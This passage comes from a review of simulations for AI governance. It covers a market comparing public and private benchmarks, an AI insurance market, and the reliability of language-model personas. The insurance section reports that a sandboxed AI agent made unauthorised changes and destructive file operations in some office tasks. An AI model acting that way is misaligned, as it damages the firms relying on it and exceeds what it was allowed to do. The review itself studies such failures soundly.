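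A fixed formula decides which skills the research improves. It gives 80% of the weight to what the developer believes benchmarks reward and 20% to what it believes users value. Developers start with a rough idea of each benchmark's weights and revise it when a score surprises them:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (actual score − predicted score) × own skill.

If a developer that is strong in coding scores higher than it predicted, it raises its estimate of the coding weight more than its estimates for skills it is weak in. The program then rescales the estimates to add up to 1.

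Developers who follow the benchmarks move away from what users need. Reasoning has an average weight of about 0.26 across the 13 benchmarks, compared with 0.18 in users' initial needs. Communication has an average weight of 0.17 in the benchmarks and a weight of 0.27 in users' initial needs.

Dave and colleagues ran two versions of the market. In one, language-model agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main runs) play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the users, the media outlet and the evaluator follow written rules. Each developer agent reads a monthly briefing and answers with a step such as "more", "same" or "much less" for each part of its budget. In the other version, every actor follows written rules. For instance, a developer moves money from research to safety after an incident.

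Chance has a large effect on who wins the market. In 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Orion Labs' final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when it had its first critical incident. The researchers therefore used the same random seeds in the runs they compared, so that a lucky early year for one developer would not be mistaken for an effect of private benchmarks. The seed does not control the language model's own randomness, so two runs with the same seed can still differ.

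### From public to private benchmarks

The main experiment compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. In the program, a private benchmark differs from a public one in two ways. The evaluator publishes its scores every three months instead of every month, and its hidden questions reward a somewhat different mix of skills.

| | Language-model agents | Rule-based agents |
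|---|---|---|
| Runs for each condition | 10 | 50 |
| Gap shrank | 10 of 13 benchmarks | 9 of 13 benchmarks |
| Gap widened | Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning, Legal Reasoning | The same three and Adversarial Robustness |

The three benchmarks in the first column widened in all ten language-model runs and in at least 96% of the rule-based runs. For Adversarial Robustness, the change was close to zero in both versions.

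Private testing looks better in a count of benchmarks than in an overall average. Dave and colleagues also list the average gap between scores and satisfaction for nine matched pairs of runs, three with each of three language models. This average was higher with private benchmarks in eight of the nine pairs, though usually by less than 0.01. It is a poor measure of how misleading individual benchmarks are, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. But the averages give no sign that hiding the questions lowered scores relative to satisfaction overall.

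Clinical Reasoning shows how a private benchmark can become more misleading. Knowledge makes up 65% of its public weights, and the hidden version shifts some of that weight to reasoning. The benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers become better at reasoning over the 40 months. If a developer's skill is 0.70 in reasoning and 0.55 in knowledge, shifting 0.15 of the weight raises its score by 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.55), or about 0.02. Its AI is no better at medicine, so users are no more satisfied.

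Advanced Math shows the opposite effect. Reasoning makes up 85% of its public weights, and its public scores are well above users' satisfaction. The hidden version gives more weight to skills in which developers are weaker, so scores fall and the gap shrinks.

Both cases follow from one formula. If a developer's skills stay the same, the gap changes by

c₁(h₁ − w₁) + c₂(h₂ − w₂) + … + c₆(h₆ − w₆),

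where h stands for the hidden weights and w for the public ones. Satisfaction does not appear in the formula because it depends on users' needs and not on the benchmark. It does affect whether a change counts as an improvement, since a higher score widens a gap that is already positive but can shrink a negative one.

### Checks on the result

In one check, the researchers kept the hidden and public weights identical and changed only how the evaluator reported scores. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce, so the delay in publishing scores does not explain the pattern. When the researchers made the hidden weights differ more and more from the public ones, each benchmark's gap moved steadily in its own direction.

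The researchers also took the developers' skills at the end of the rule-based runs and scored them with both sets of weights. This rescoring reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and 93–96% of the total size of the changes, so any difference in the skills that developers built up could explain only a little of the result.

The two versions of the market matched in direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, which suggests that the result is not a quirk of the language model. Private testing also shrank the largest gaps in runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 (three runs per condition for each model). But all these runs use the same scoring formula, so their agreement cannot show that the formula is realistic.

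Changing the set of benchmarks had a larger effect. The researchers tried nine sets in the rule-based version, with 30 runs each. Instruction Following widened in every run. Clinical and Legal Reasoning nearly always widened with the original set, but never when the opening set included a benchmark of specialist expertise. An evaluator deciding whether to hide a medical benchmark would therefore need to know which other benchmarks developers were pursuing.

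The results also depend on which users are counted. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among the groups that care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. General Capability and two coding benchmarks now widened, while Instruction Following shrank. A regulator concerned with hospitals could therefore draw a different conclusion from the same scores than one concerned with the public as a whole.

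### What the 40 months add

A short formula explains the result, but the simulation may still be necessary because the formula needs the developers' skills as an input, and its accuracy depends on when those skills are measured. The formula gets the direction right on all 13 benchmarks when it uses developers' skills at the end of a run, but gets three wrong when it uses their starting skills: Clinical Reasoning, Instruction Following and Safety Evaluation.

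At the start, the six developers' average skill is 0.45 in reasoning and 0.43 in knowledge, so moving credit between them makes almost no difference, and smaller changes in the other weights can decide the direction of the effect. The average across all six skills then rises from 0.36 to 0.58, and some skills improve more than others because developers follow the benchmarks. The simulation's contribution was to work out this imbalance. Someone who applied the formula on the first day would have predicted the opposite effect of private testing on Clinical Reasoning.

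That contribution is modest. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the developers' final skills from their starting skills and budgets, and put its predictions into the formula. This explained 97.4% of the variation in how the gaps changed in the language-model runs. Using the skills from the full simulation raised the figure by only 0.2 percentage points. Dave and colleagues caution that this comparison does not measure what the 40 months add, because most of the variation is between benchmarks and comes from differences in weights that both methods take as given. The statistical model was also fitted to completed simulation runs, so it could not have replaced them entirely.

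Still, under the formula, the funders, the regulator and the media can affect this result only by changing which skills developers build. A much smaller simulation, with just developers, benchmarks and users, might have given the same answer. The larger market would be more useful for questions about money or market share, which have no short formula.

### Would developers respond to secrecy?

In the rule-based runs, private testing changed how the evaluator scored developers' skills but hardly changed the skills themselves. Yet one of the main reasons to hide a test is to change how developers behave.

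Truong, Wang and colleagues review economic models of this effect in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* In one, an employer randomly chooses between two ways of weighting performance measures and does not tell the worker which. The worker then has to spread effort across several tasks instead of concentrating on whichever pays best. By the same reasoning, a developer that faced secret tests might build a more balanced AI.

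The simulation leaves little room for such a response. Developers never see a benchmark's exact weights, even when the benchmark is public, so making it private removes less information than it would in reality. Rule-based developers also keep the same priorities among benchmarks throughout a run. Language-model agents can change those priorities, but they cannot change the formula that gives benchmarks 80% of the weight in research and users 20%. A real company that could no longer prepare for a test might focus more on its customers, so the Lucas critique applies here too.

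A developer might also try harder to work out what the hidden questions reward. The prompts describe private benchmarks neutrally and do not suggest exploiting them. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that instructing developers to pursue the hidden weights could change which gaps widen. They did not rescore the language-model runs, so it is less clear how much the developers in those runs changed their behavior.

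### Simulated weights and real benchmarks

The benchmark weights are the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers assigned them by hand, using real benchmarks as a guide, and classify them as "stipulated", meaning that no data directly support the values. They also set the hidden weights by hand, basing the intended distance between public and hidden weights on two kinds of data: how much higher models scored on public questions than on comparable unseen ones, and how closely scores on related benchmarks agree. For most benchmarks, the actual distance was smaller than intended. These data also give no basis for choosing which skills should gain credit when a particular benchmark becomes private, and that choice determines which gaps widen.

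The difference in weights represents several problems at once, including memorised questions, training on similar tasks and hidden questions that test other skills. But simulated developers cannot memorise questions, and apart from noise, a public score reflects the AI's true skills, so leaked answers cannot raise it directly. The simulation therefore leaves out the most familiar benefit of a private test and focuses on a possible side effect.

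A private test may deliver only part of that benefit. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one of them. Another of the five arises during the evaluation, when a model obtains information it should not have.

Truong and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the simulation, recommend keeping a benchmark's questions secret while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its publisher keeps the live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The simulated condition with identical weights is close to this arrangement, and private reporting had no consistent effect on the gap in that condition. An evaluator who hides a test could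 reasonably conclude that the hidden questions should measure the mix of skills described publicly.

Researchers can study the skills behind real scores instead of inventing weights. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Scores reflected both a general ability and abilities specific to each benchmark, and larger models did not improve uniformly across benchmarks. This supports the idea that skills can develop unevenly. The analysis does not show which real benchmarks behave like Clinical Reasoning, which would require comparing public and hidden questions from the same benchmark.

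The simulated market is also narrow. It has one jurisdiction and six developers, and no developer can enter or leave. Its users rely heavily on public leaderboards. The findings may not apply to hospitals that can buy only approved systems, or to companies that test AI on their own data before buying it.

### Hypotheses for later tests

The study most clearly answers the second of the four questions for a simulated policy test, whether a result holds under other assumptions. The broad finding that private testing can help on some benchmarks and hurt on others holds when the seed, language model or benchmark set changes, but the list of benchmarks it hurts does not stay the same.

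There is little to report on the other three questions. In the simulated market, one developer usually comes to dominate, and early incidents have lasting effects. Both patterns are emergent, but the researchers do not compare them with real data. The simulation has not forecast new data or predicted the effect of a real change in testing. Nobody can observe the same AI market under both public and private benchmarks, and true skill and satisfaction are hard to measure in any market. Dave and colleagues therefore present their results as hypotheses and say of the simulation, "It predicts no real market."

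Researchers could run a partial test when a real evaluator plans to make a benchmark private. They could first estimate which skills the public and hidden questions reward, then publish a forecast of whose scores will rise. Afterwards they could compare the new scores with ratings from people who use the models for the kind of work the benchmark covers.

The researchers also suggest using the market to study laws. For a transparency mandate, the simulated regulator would make developers reveal how they divide their research budgets or how their models perform on internal tests. For an audit, a developer would promise a level of safety spending, and the regulator would check later and penalize the developer for breaking the promise. Neither experiment has taken place. In the existing runs, audits are advisory and cannot block a release, though they slow the developer's research for three months.

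A small trial of another question suggests these experiments may be harder to interpret. The researchers let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts at its benchmarks and early information about new ones. Across 30 pairs of rule-based runs, the market became slightly more concentrated on average, but the change could easily have been due to chance. In the only two pairs of language-model runs, it became less concentrated.

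## Case: insurance against AI failures

An AI agent with access to a company's files can delete the wrong ones, and the company usually bears the cost. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market in which 300 firms decide whether to adopt AI and whether to insure against its failures. When insurance was available, more firms adopted AI and fewer went bankrupt. But the program's formulas produce part of this result, and the simulation leaves out two of the main ways insurance can fail.

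### Vendors, insurers and a round of trading

The firms belong to 11 industries and differ in size, cash and traits such as tolerance for risk. They can buy AI from four vendors:

| Vendor | Strategy | List fee for 30 rounds | Productivity setting | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Stability | $2,800 | 0.0110 | 0.62 |
| Beta | Productivity | $2,200 | 0.0130 | 0.82 |
| Gamma | Specialised by industry | $1,600 | 0.0125 | 1.10 |
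| Delta | Low cost | $1,200 | 0.0120 | 1.05 |

Four private insurers offer cover. A backstop insurer can also offer it to firms with a strong need for insurance that cannot find an acceptable private policy. Each run covers 300 days in 100 rounds, and each round has six phases:

1. The program removes expired contracts and updates the figures on adoption, insurance and recent claims.
2. Vendors and insurers publish their offers, and news of earlier failures spreads among neighbouring firms.
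3. Each firm sees up to three vendors, one chosen at random and the others weighted by marketing, reputation and fit with the firm's industry.
4. Firms decide whether to adopt, renew or drop AI, and whether to seek insurance.
5. Firms bargain with vendors and insurers over price.
6. The program adds each firm's gains and losses, pays valid claims and closes any firm whose cash has fallen below zero.

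Qwen3-8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes the firms' decisions and bargains for both the firms and the insurers, but formulas limit its choices. A firm adopts AI only if the model answers yes and gives a score between 0 and 1 that exceeds a threshold set by a formula. Another formula sets the insurers' opening prices, and a third picks the policy that a firm will bargain over.

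### From a failed office task to a financial loss

Yuan and colleagues collected failure data by having an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where mistakes do no real damage. The agent, which also ran on Qwen3-8B, did jobs such as summarising documents, updating records and clearing out old files. A checking program with fixed rules found failures in 5,796 tasks, or 8.5%.

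The failures really happened, but their costs are assumptions. An incomplete task starts at $300, an unauthorised change at $8,000 and a destructive file operation at $12,000. The program adjusts this amount for the firm's size and the type of task, then converts the result, L, into a loss:

loss = L × risk multiplier × (0.45 + 0.70 × AI dependence) × 3.35 × 0.70 × tail multiplier.

AI dependence is a number between 0 and 1, and the tail multiplier rises above 1 for severe failures. For an Alpha customer of average dependence, an L of $300 produces a loss of about $390, while an L of $8,000 produces a loss of about $40,000. The largest private insurer would pay 62% of the larger loss, or about $25,000.

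Yuan and colleagues report that Delta had the lowest average task error, but every vendor's failures come from the same agent, so Delta's lower error can only reflect which firms chose it.

### Adoption and bankruptcies

The researchers ran the market with and without insurance, using three random seeds. In each pair of runs, the firms faced the same task failures.

| Average at the end of the run | Without insurance | With insurance |
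|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital of firms, vendors and insurers | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |
| Severe losses left with firms | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

The adoption gap was 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 percentage points in the three pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is wide, from about 0.1 to 18.7 points. The runs therefore support a positive effect in this model, but its size is very uncertain. The bankruptcy averages come from 13 failed firms without insurance and 4 with it.

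The interval reflects only differences between seeds. All three pairs used the same 300 firms. They apparently also shared the same failure records, because the 30,000 records are just enough for one run of 300 firms over 100 rounds. Using a different population of firms for each pair would have been a harder test.

Insurance also brought adoption forward more than it raised the final level. The adoption gap averaged 26 to 30 points over the course of the runs, well above the gap at the end. A longer simulation might have ended with a smaller gap.

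Yuan and colleagues checked seven assumptions by raising and lowering each one, often by only about 10%, using a single seed. Insurance raised adoption in all 14 checks, by 3.85 to 12.59 points, and never increased bankruptcies. But the size of the increase varied erratically. It was 5.92 points with the original settings and the same seed, and above 12 both when firms had fewer neighbours and when they had more, so small changes to a run can apparently shift it by several points.

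A more serious doubt is that the benefit seems to depend heavily on how often Qwen3-8B chooses to insure. In a version with rule-based firms, only 41% of firms had a policy, compared with 82% of the language-model firms. An average of 4.67 rule-based firms went bankrupt, slightly more than the 4.33 among language-model firms with no access to insurance. The rule-based firms' final adoption was 75.84%, close to that of the language-model firms without insurance. The rule-based version ran only with insurance available, so it cannot show whether insurance would make those firms adopt more AI. The two versions also differ in how firms choose vendors and bargain, which may explain some of the difference in results.

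### Checks that the code was bound to pass

Yuan and colleagues report 13 formal tests of whether the market behaves plausibly, and the simulation passed them all. Several of these tests only confirm that the program followed its instructions:

- Firms saw three vendors instead of four. The code shows them three.
- Firms renewed contracts only when the old ones expired. The code allows renewal at no other time.
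- Firms preferred cheaper policies with better cover. The formula that picks the policy rewards both.
- Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then faster. The adoption threshold falls over time and as a firm's neighbours adopt AI, which favours such a curve.

These checks can catch programming errors, but they provide no evidence about real companies.

The main result has a similar problem, because the program's formula lowers the adoption threshold whenever an insurance market exists, even for a firm that has bought no policy. Without the market, the program reduces the influence of neighbours' AI adoption on a firm by a fifth. With the market, this reduction shrinks as more neighbours insure, and a separate term lowers the threshold a little further.

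Suppose that on day 150 half of a firm's neighbours use AI, and that in the market with insurance they all have policies. For a firm with average traits and no bad experiences, the threshold is about 0.68 without insurance and 0.64 with it. Qwen3-8B also receives the threshold before it produces its score. Each new adopter makes adoption easier for its neighbours, so a small reduction in the threshold can have a large effect. Yuan and colleagues did not run a version without these terms, so it is unclear how much of the 9.41-point gap came from the language model's own response to insurance.

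Some of the checks do use outside evidence. Based on European statistics, the researchers expected large firms to use AI more than medium-sized ones, and medium-sized ones more than small ones. This order held in 61% of rounds after the early period, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The researchers also cite a field experiment in Ghana in which farmers with rainfall insurance made riskier investments. Both comparisons test the direction of an effect but not its size.

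Insurance uptake in the simulation looks high compared with real figures. A new kind of insurance reached 82% of all firms in 300 days. Insurers have sold policies against cyberattacks since the late 1990s, and 62% of small British businesses had such insurance, up from 49% a year earlier, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025).

### More adoption and more losses

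Yuan and colleagues treat higher adoption as a benefit, and in their model it nearly always is. A firm with average assets that uses Beta gains about $860 per round if nothing goes wrong, for a list fee of about $73. The model doesn't count harm to customers or the public, so insurance that encourages more firms to use such a product will usually make the simulated economy richer.

The published totals are less favourable to insurance if the aim of governance is to reduce failures. With insurance, firms bore $3.08 million of severe losses and insurers paid another $4.70 million. The total of $7.78 million was about 68% more than the $4.64 million lost without insurance, presumably because more firms used AI for longer. If some of those failures had harmed customers, insurance would have increased that harm too.

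Insurers also received most of the financial gain. They started with $26.5 million in capital, which Yuan and colleagues report grew by about 10%, or roughly $2.6 million. Total capital was only $2.1 million higher than in the market without insurance, so firms and vendors together must have ended up about half a million dollars worse off. Vendors probably earned more in fees, which would make the firms' shortfall larger. Insurance may still be worth buying, since a firm may reasonably pay more on average to avoid ruin, but the shortfall qualifies the claim that insurance reduced firms' financial exposure.

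### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. Suppose a firm can cut its expected losses by $2,000 by spending $1,000 on checking its AI's work. Without insurance, the checks are worth the money. If an insurer pays 62% of any loss, the checks save the firm only $760, which is less than they cost, so it has a reason to stop checking.

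Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to make claims are also the most likely to buy insurance, and the insurer can't tell which customers they are. Suppose half of firms have expected losses of $1,000 and the other half $3,000. An insurer that charges everyone $2,000 may lose many of the safer firms. Its remaining customers then cost it more than $2,000 each on average, so it has to raise the price, and more of the safer firms leave. In the worst case, this continues until only the riskier firms have insurance.

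Yuan and colleagues hold both problems constant. The agent's task failures are the same with and without insurance, so a firm cannot become more careless after buying it. The Lucas critique applies here, because the policy changes while the behaviour behind the failures stays fixed. The researchers acknowledge that these problems could weaken the benefits of insurance, but add that insurers might also require safety measures, which could strengthen those benefits.

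Evidence from other insurance markets is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe a more encouraging case, in which US malpractice insurers pooled their claims data to help make anaesthesia safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the optimistic view.

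The simulation also leaves out failures that affect many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business AI deployments, and a defect in one could lead to thousands of simultaneous claims. The simulated firms share vendors, but the program never makes one vendor's product fail for all its customers in the same round. It also pays valid claims immediately, before it checks whether a firm is bankrupt, whereas a firm that had to wait months for its money might not survive. Yuan and colleagues propose testing both assumptions.

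### What real AI insurance could test

Actual AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a small specialist market with coverage limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some insurers already try to control moral hazard. AIUC, for instance, requires customers to obtain a safety certification that involves quarterly testing by outsiders.

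Demand appears strong in surveys. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers from Jia, Eling and Wang's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Sales figures would be a better check on the simulated firms, because survey respondents don't have to buy the cover they say they want. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers report how many AI policies they have sold, the premiums they collect and the share of those premiums they pay out in claims.

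Claims data could also replace the assumed costs. CSIS lists real losses from false AI-generated content ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information, to $25 million, after criminals used a deepfake to defraud the engineering firm Arup. Mistakes in office files cover only a small part of that range.

The best opportunity to test the main result may come as insurers withdraw cover. Many older business policies do not mention AI and so may cover it by default. Three standard clauses that let US insurers exclude generative AI became available in January 2026. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) notes that we may not learn how widely insurers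 use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

CSIS reports that approval of the exclusions varies widely between states. Researchers could therefore publish a forecast of how AI use will differ between similar firms that lose cover at different times, then compare it with what happens. If the simulation is right, firms that lose cover should adopt AI more slowly.

The comparison would need information about what firms believe their policies cover as well as what they do cover, because a firm that does not know it has lost its cover has no reason to change its plans. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

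## Whether language models can stand in for people and firms

In the trust game and the insurance market, a language model replaced a formula for agents' decisions. This may offer a way around what Farmer and Foley called "the major challenge" of agent-based modelling, which is specifying how agents behave and, above all, how they decide. Modellers can describe a character and a situation to a language model in ordinary words and let it choose an action, even when they have no records to derive rules from, as with AI developers under a law that does not exist yet.

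Critics of agent-based models had long complained that the agents followed simple rules and lacked the beliefs, memories and stories that shape real decisions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain that language models seem to answer this complaint because they learned from vast amounts of human writing. Language models may also help with the Lucas critique, because an agent built on one can read a new bill and look for a loophole the modeller never thought of. But such an agent is useful to a legislator only if real companies would respond similarly.

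### The layout of a persona

A language-model agent usually gets its character from a persona, a short description in its prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of this description matters. All their personas described the same player, who thinks strategically and wants the highest payoff. One version was a paragraph, another a bulleted list, and another a table.

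The agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points in any single round, but two players who always cooperate end up with three times as many points as two who always defect.

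Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, changing the persona from prose to a bulleted list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted cooperation between copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 1 point. A researcher using GPT-5.2 would have reached opposite conclusions about whether strategic players cooperate, depending on the format of the persona.

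A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives cooperation rates for GPT-5.2 of 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with the list. It also reports the largest difference, in percentage points, that each kind of change made to cooperation:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
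| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The figure for DeepSeek is higher here than in the first paper because it is the largest gap between any two of the three layouts. DeepSeek was also slightly more sensitive to how the game was described, for example in moral terms, than to how the persona was laid out. A modeller therefore cannot assume that a setting that made no difference to one model will make no difference to another.

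The program counted any answer it could not read after one retry as a defection. This could affect these results, because a layout that produced more garbled answers would look less cooperative. The program's logs record these failures. All four models also have successors, which may be more or less sensitive.

### An argument about AI regulation

The team's other simulation, which has no payoffs, places 100 agents on a social network and gives each a fixed opinion, on a five-point scale, about whether advanced AI should be regulated. Over 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and decide whether to post, repost, reply or do nothing. An echo chamber forms if agents interact mostly with others who share their view.

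With GPT-5.2, the result depended on who was connected to whom at the start. When connected agents were only slightly more likely than chance to hold similar views, 46% of interactions were within the same camp. A modest increase in that similarity raised the figure to 54%. Ye and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw, because real networks also differ in this way. The finding therefore applies only to some networks. The layout of a persona, however, corresponds to nothing in a real network, so we can learn little about society from a result that depends on it.

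Layout also affected this simulation. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas' bullet points as prose. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose, they interacted across camps more often, and the network was less divided at the end. Counting only posts, reposts and replies would not have revealed the change.

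The two papers' results differ for some of the other settings. In the first, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, how often agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of posts did not. Both papers used nearly the same design and 30 runs per condition, so 30 runs may be too few to measure small effects reliably.

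### Audits and their cost

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. Their checklist, TRAILS, covers 13 kinds of choice. Eight concern the simulated system, such as the language model and the network, and five concern how the prompt presents that system. The researcher states a claim, decides in advance which changes should leave it intact, and then makes those changes. Based on the results, the researcher classes the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Claims about policy need the most demanding audits, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

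Audits require many runs, which can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg, in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, estimate the cost for 100 agents who each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the larger figure as half a million dollars, but this does not follow from their own prices.)

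A simulation can pass such an audit and still be wrong about people, since all its versions may share the same mistake. Detecting such a mistake requires comparing the simulation with human behaviour.

### How researchers have checked their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact, found in a search they completed in March 2025. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking whether the agents' conversations seemed believable. Some researchers had a language model do the judging. Most of the studies relied on a single run.

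Other studies compared their results objectively with human data, but did not always test what mattered. For example, researchers might build a simulated social network to study recommendation algorithms, then check whether its posts read like real ones, even though an algorithm's effect depends much more on who reacts to whom.

Reproducing a known social pattern is also weaker evidence when the agents are language models. A model's training data may include the studies that describe the pattern, so the model could be repeating a published result. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. Modellers can reduce the risk by testing against patterns that researchers discovered after the model's training ended.

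Larooij and Törnberg doubt that simulations with language models as agents can yet contribute much to social science. A simple model such as Schelling's grid is useful because a reader can see why the pattern appears, and using a language model makes that harder. A detailed model is useful if it matches the world closely, but researchers have shown this for few of these simulations. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using them early in a project, to explore ideas that researchers then test in other ways.

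### Simulated people built from interviews

The best evidence in favour comes from simulations of individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and an AI interviewer spoke to each for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about each person and predicted answers it had not seen.

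The table shows how often different methods matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
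| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often base simulated people on demographic details such as age, sex and politics, but these predicted participants' answers hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer method and the participants' own consistency. A conventional statistical method did almost as well, at 72.6%, but it needed other people's answers to the question it was predicting. Claude didn't need those answers, which is an advantage for questions that nobody has yet asked in a survey.

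Some other evidence is also encouraging. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, although the test questions came from families of surveys it had seen in training. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which language models predicted the results of economic field experiments, though the models had blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

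Predicting a policy's effect is more like predicting the result of an experiment than predicting survey answers. But simulated people tend to exaggerate the effects of experimental treatments. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues used, adding interviews and surveys to demographic details reduced the exaggeration by about 46% (confidence interval 27% to 73%). A simulation could therefore get the direction of a policy's effect right and still overstate its size.

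### Too little variety

Simulated people also vary too little. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics varied less than real participants, and that using interviews and surveys closed 57% of the gap. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy, warns that synthetic answers can be less varied than human ones.

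A simulation that understates how much companies differ can make a fine look more effective than it is, even when the simulation gets the average right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that companies gain an average of $1 million by ignoring a safety rule, and a company ignores it whenever its gain exceeds the fine. If the gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $500,000, a fine of $1.5 million leaves 16% of companies better off breaking the rule. If a simulation halves the standard deviation, the figure falls to about 2%, and the simulated regulator would conclude that the fine had nearly solved the problem.

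Richer information did not improve predictions of every kind of behaviour. Participants played five economic games for real money, including a trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude's average error in predicting their choices was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first by an average of 0.21. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money.

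These results are a warning for AI governance, because a company deciding whether to comply with a law is more like a player in such a game than like someone answering an opinion survey. Modellers also can't simply assume that language models are too rational and correct for that. In the trust game, simulated users played by GPT-4o often refused an option with a higher payoff, and those played by a different model chose differently.

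### From individual answers to groups

Park and colleagues' participants answered on their own, and no simulated person's answer affected anyone else's. In a market, each agent's choice changes the situation the next agent faces, so a simulation that is accurate about individuals may still be wrong about the group.

Ye and colleagues had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed strategies, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, and against other language-model agents. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a list altered its cooperation by 27 percentage points on average against the fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. The effect was probably larger between copies because one agent's defection provokes the other to defect, and neither then returns to cooperation. Interaction also amplified the effect of layout in Claude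 Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have shown how large the effect is when they interact.

Groups of agents can also behave differently from groups of people. One simulation in Larooij and Törnberg's review reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later votes, but its agents followed the herd more readily than people do.

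Using more agents does not necessarily help. If the errors of n agents each have a standard deviation of s and any two have a correlation of r, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose a single agent's error, s, is typically 10 percentage points. If the errors of 100 agents are unrelated, their average is typically off by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when every agent runs on the same model, the average is typically off by about 7 points, and using a million agents would hardly reduce that.

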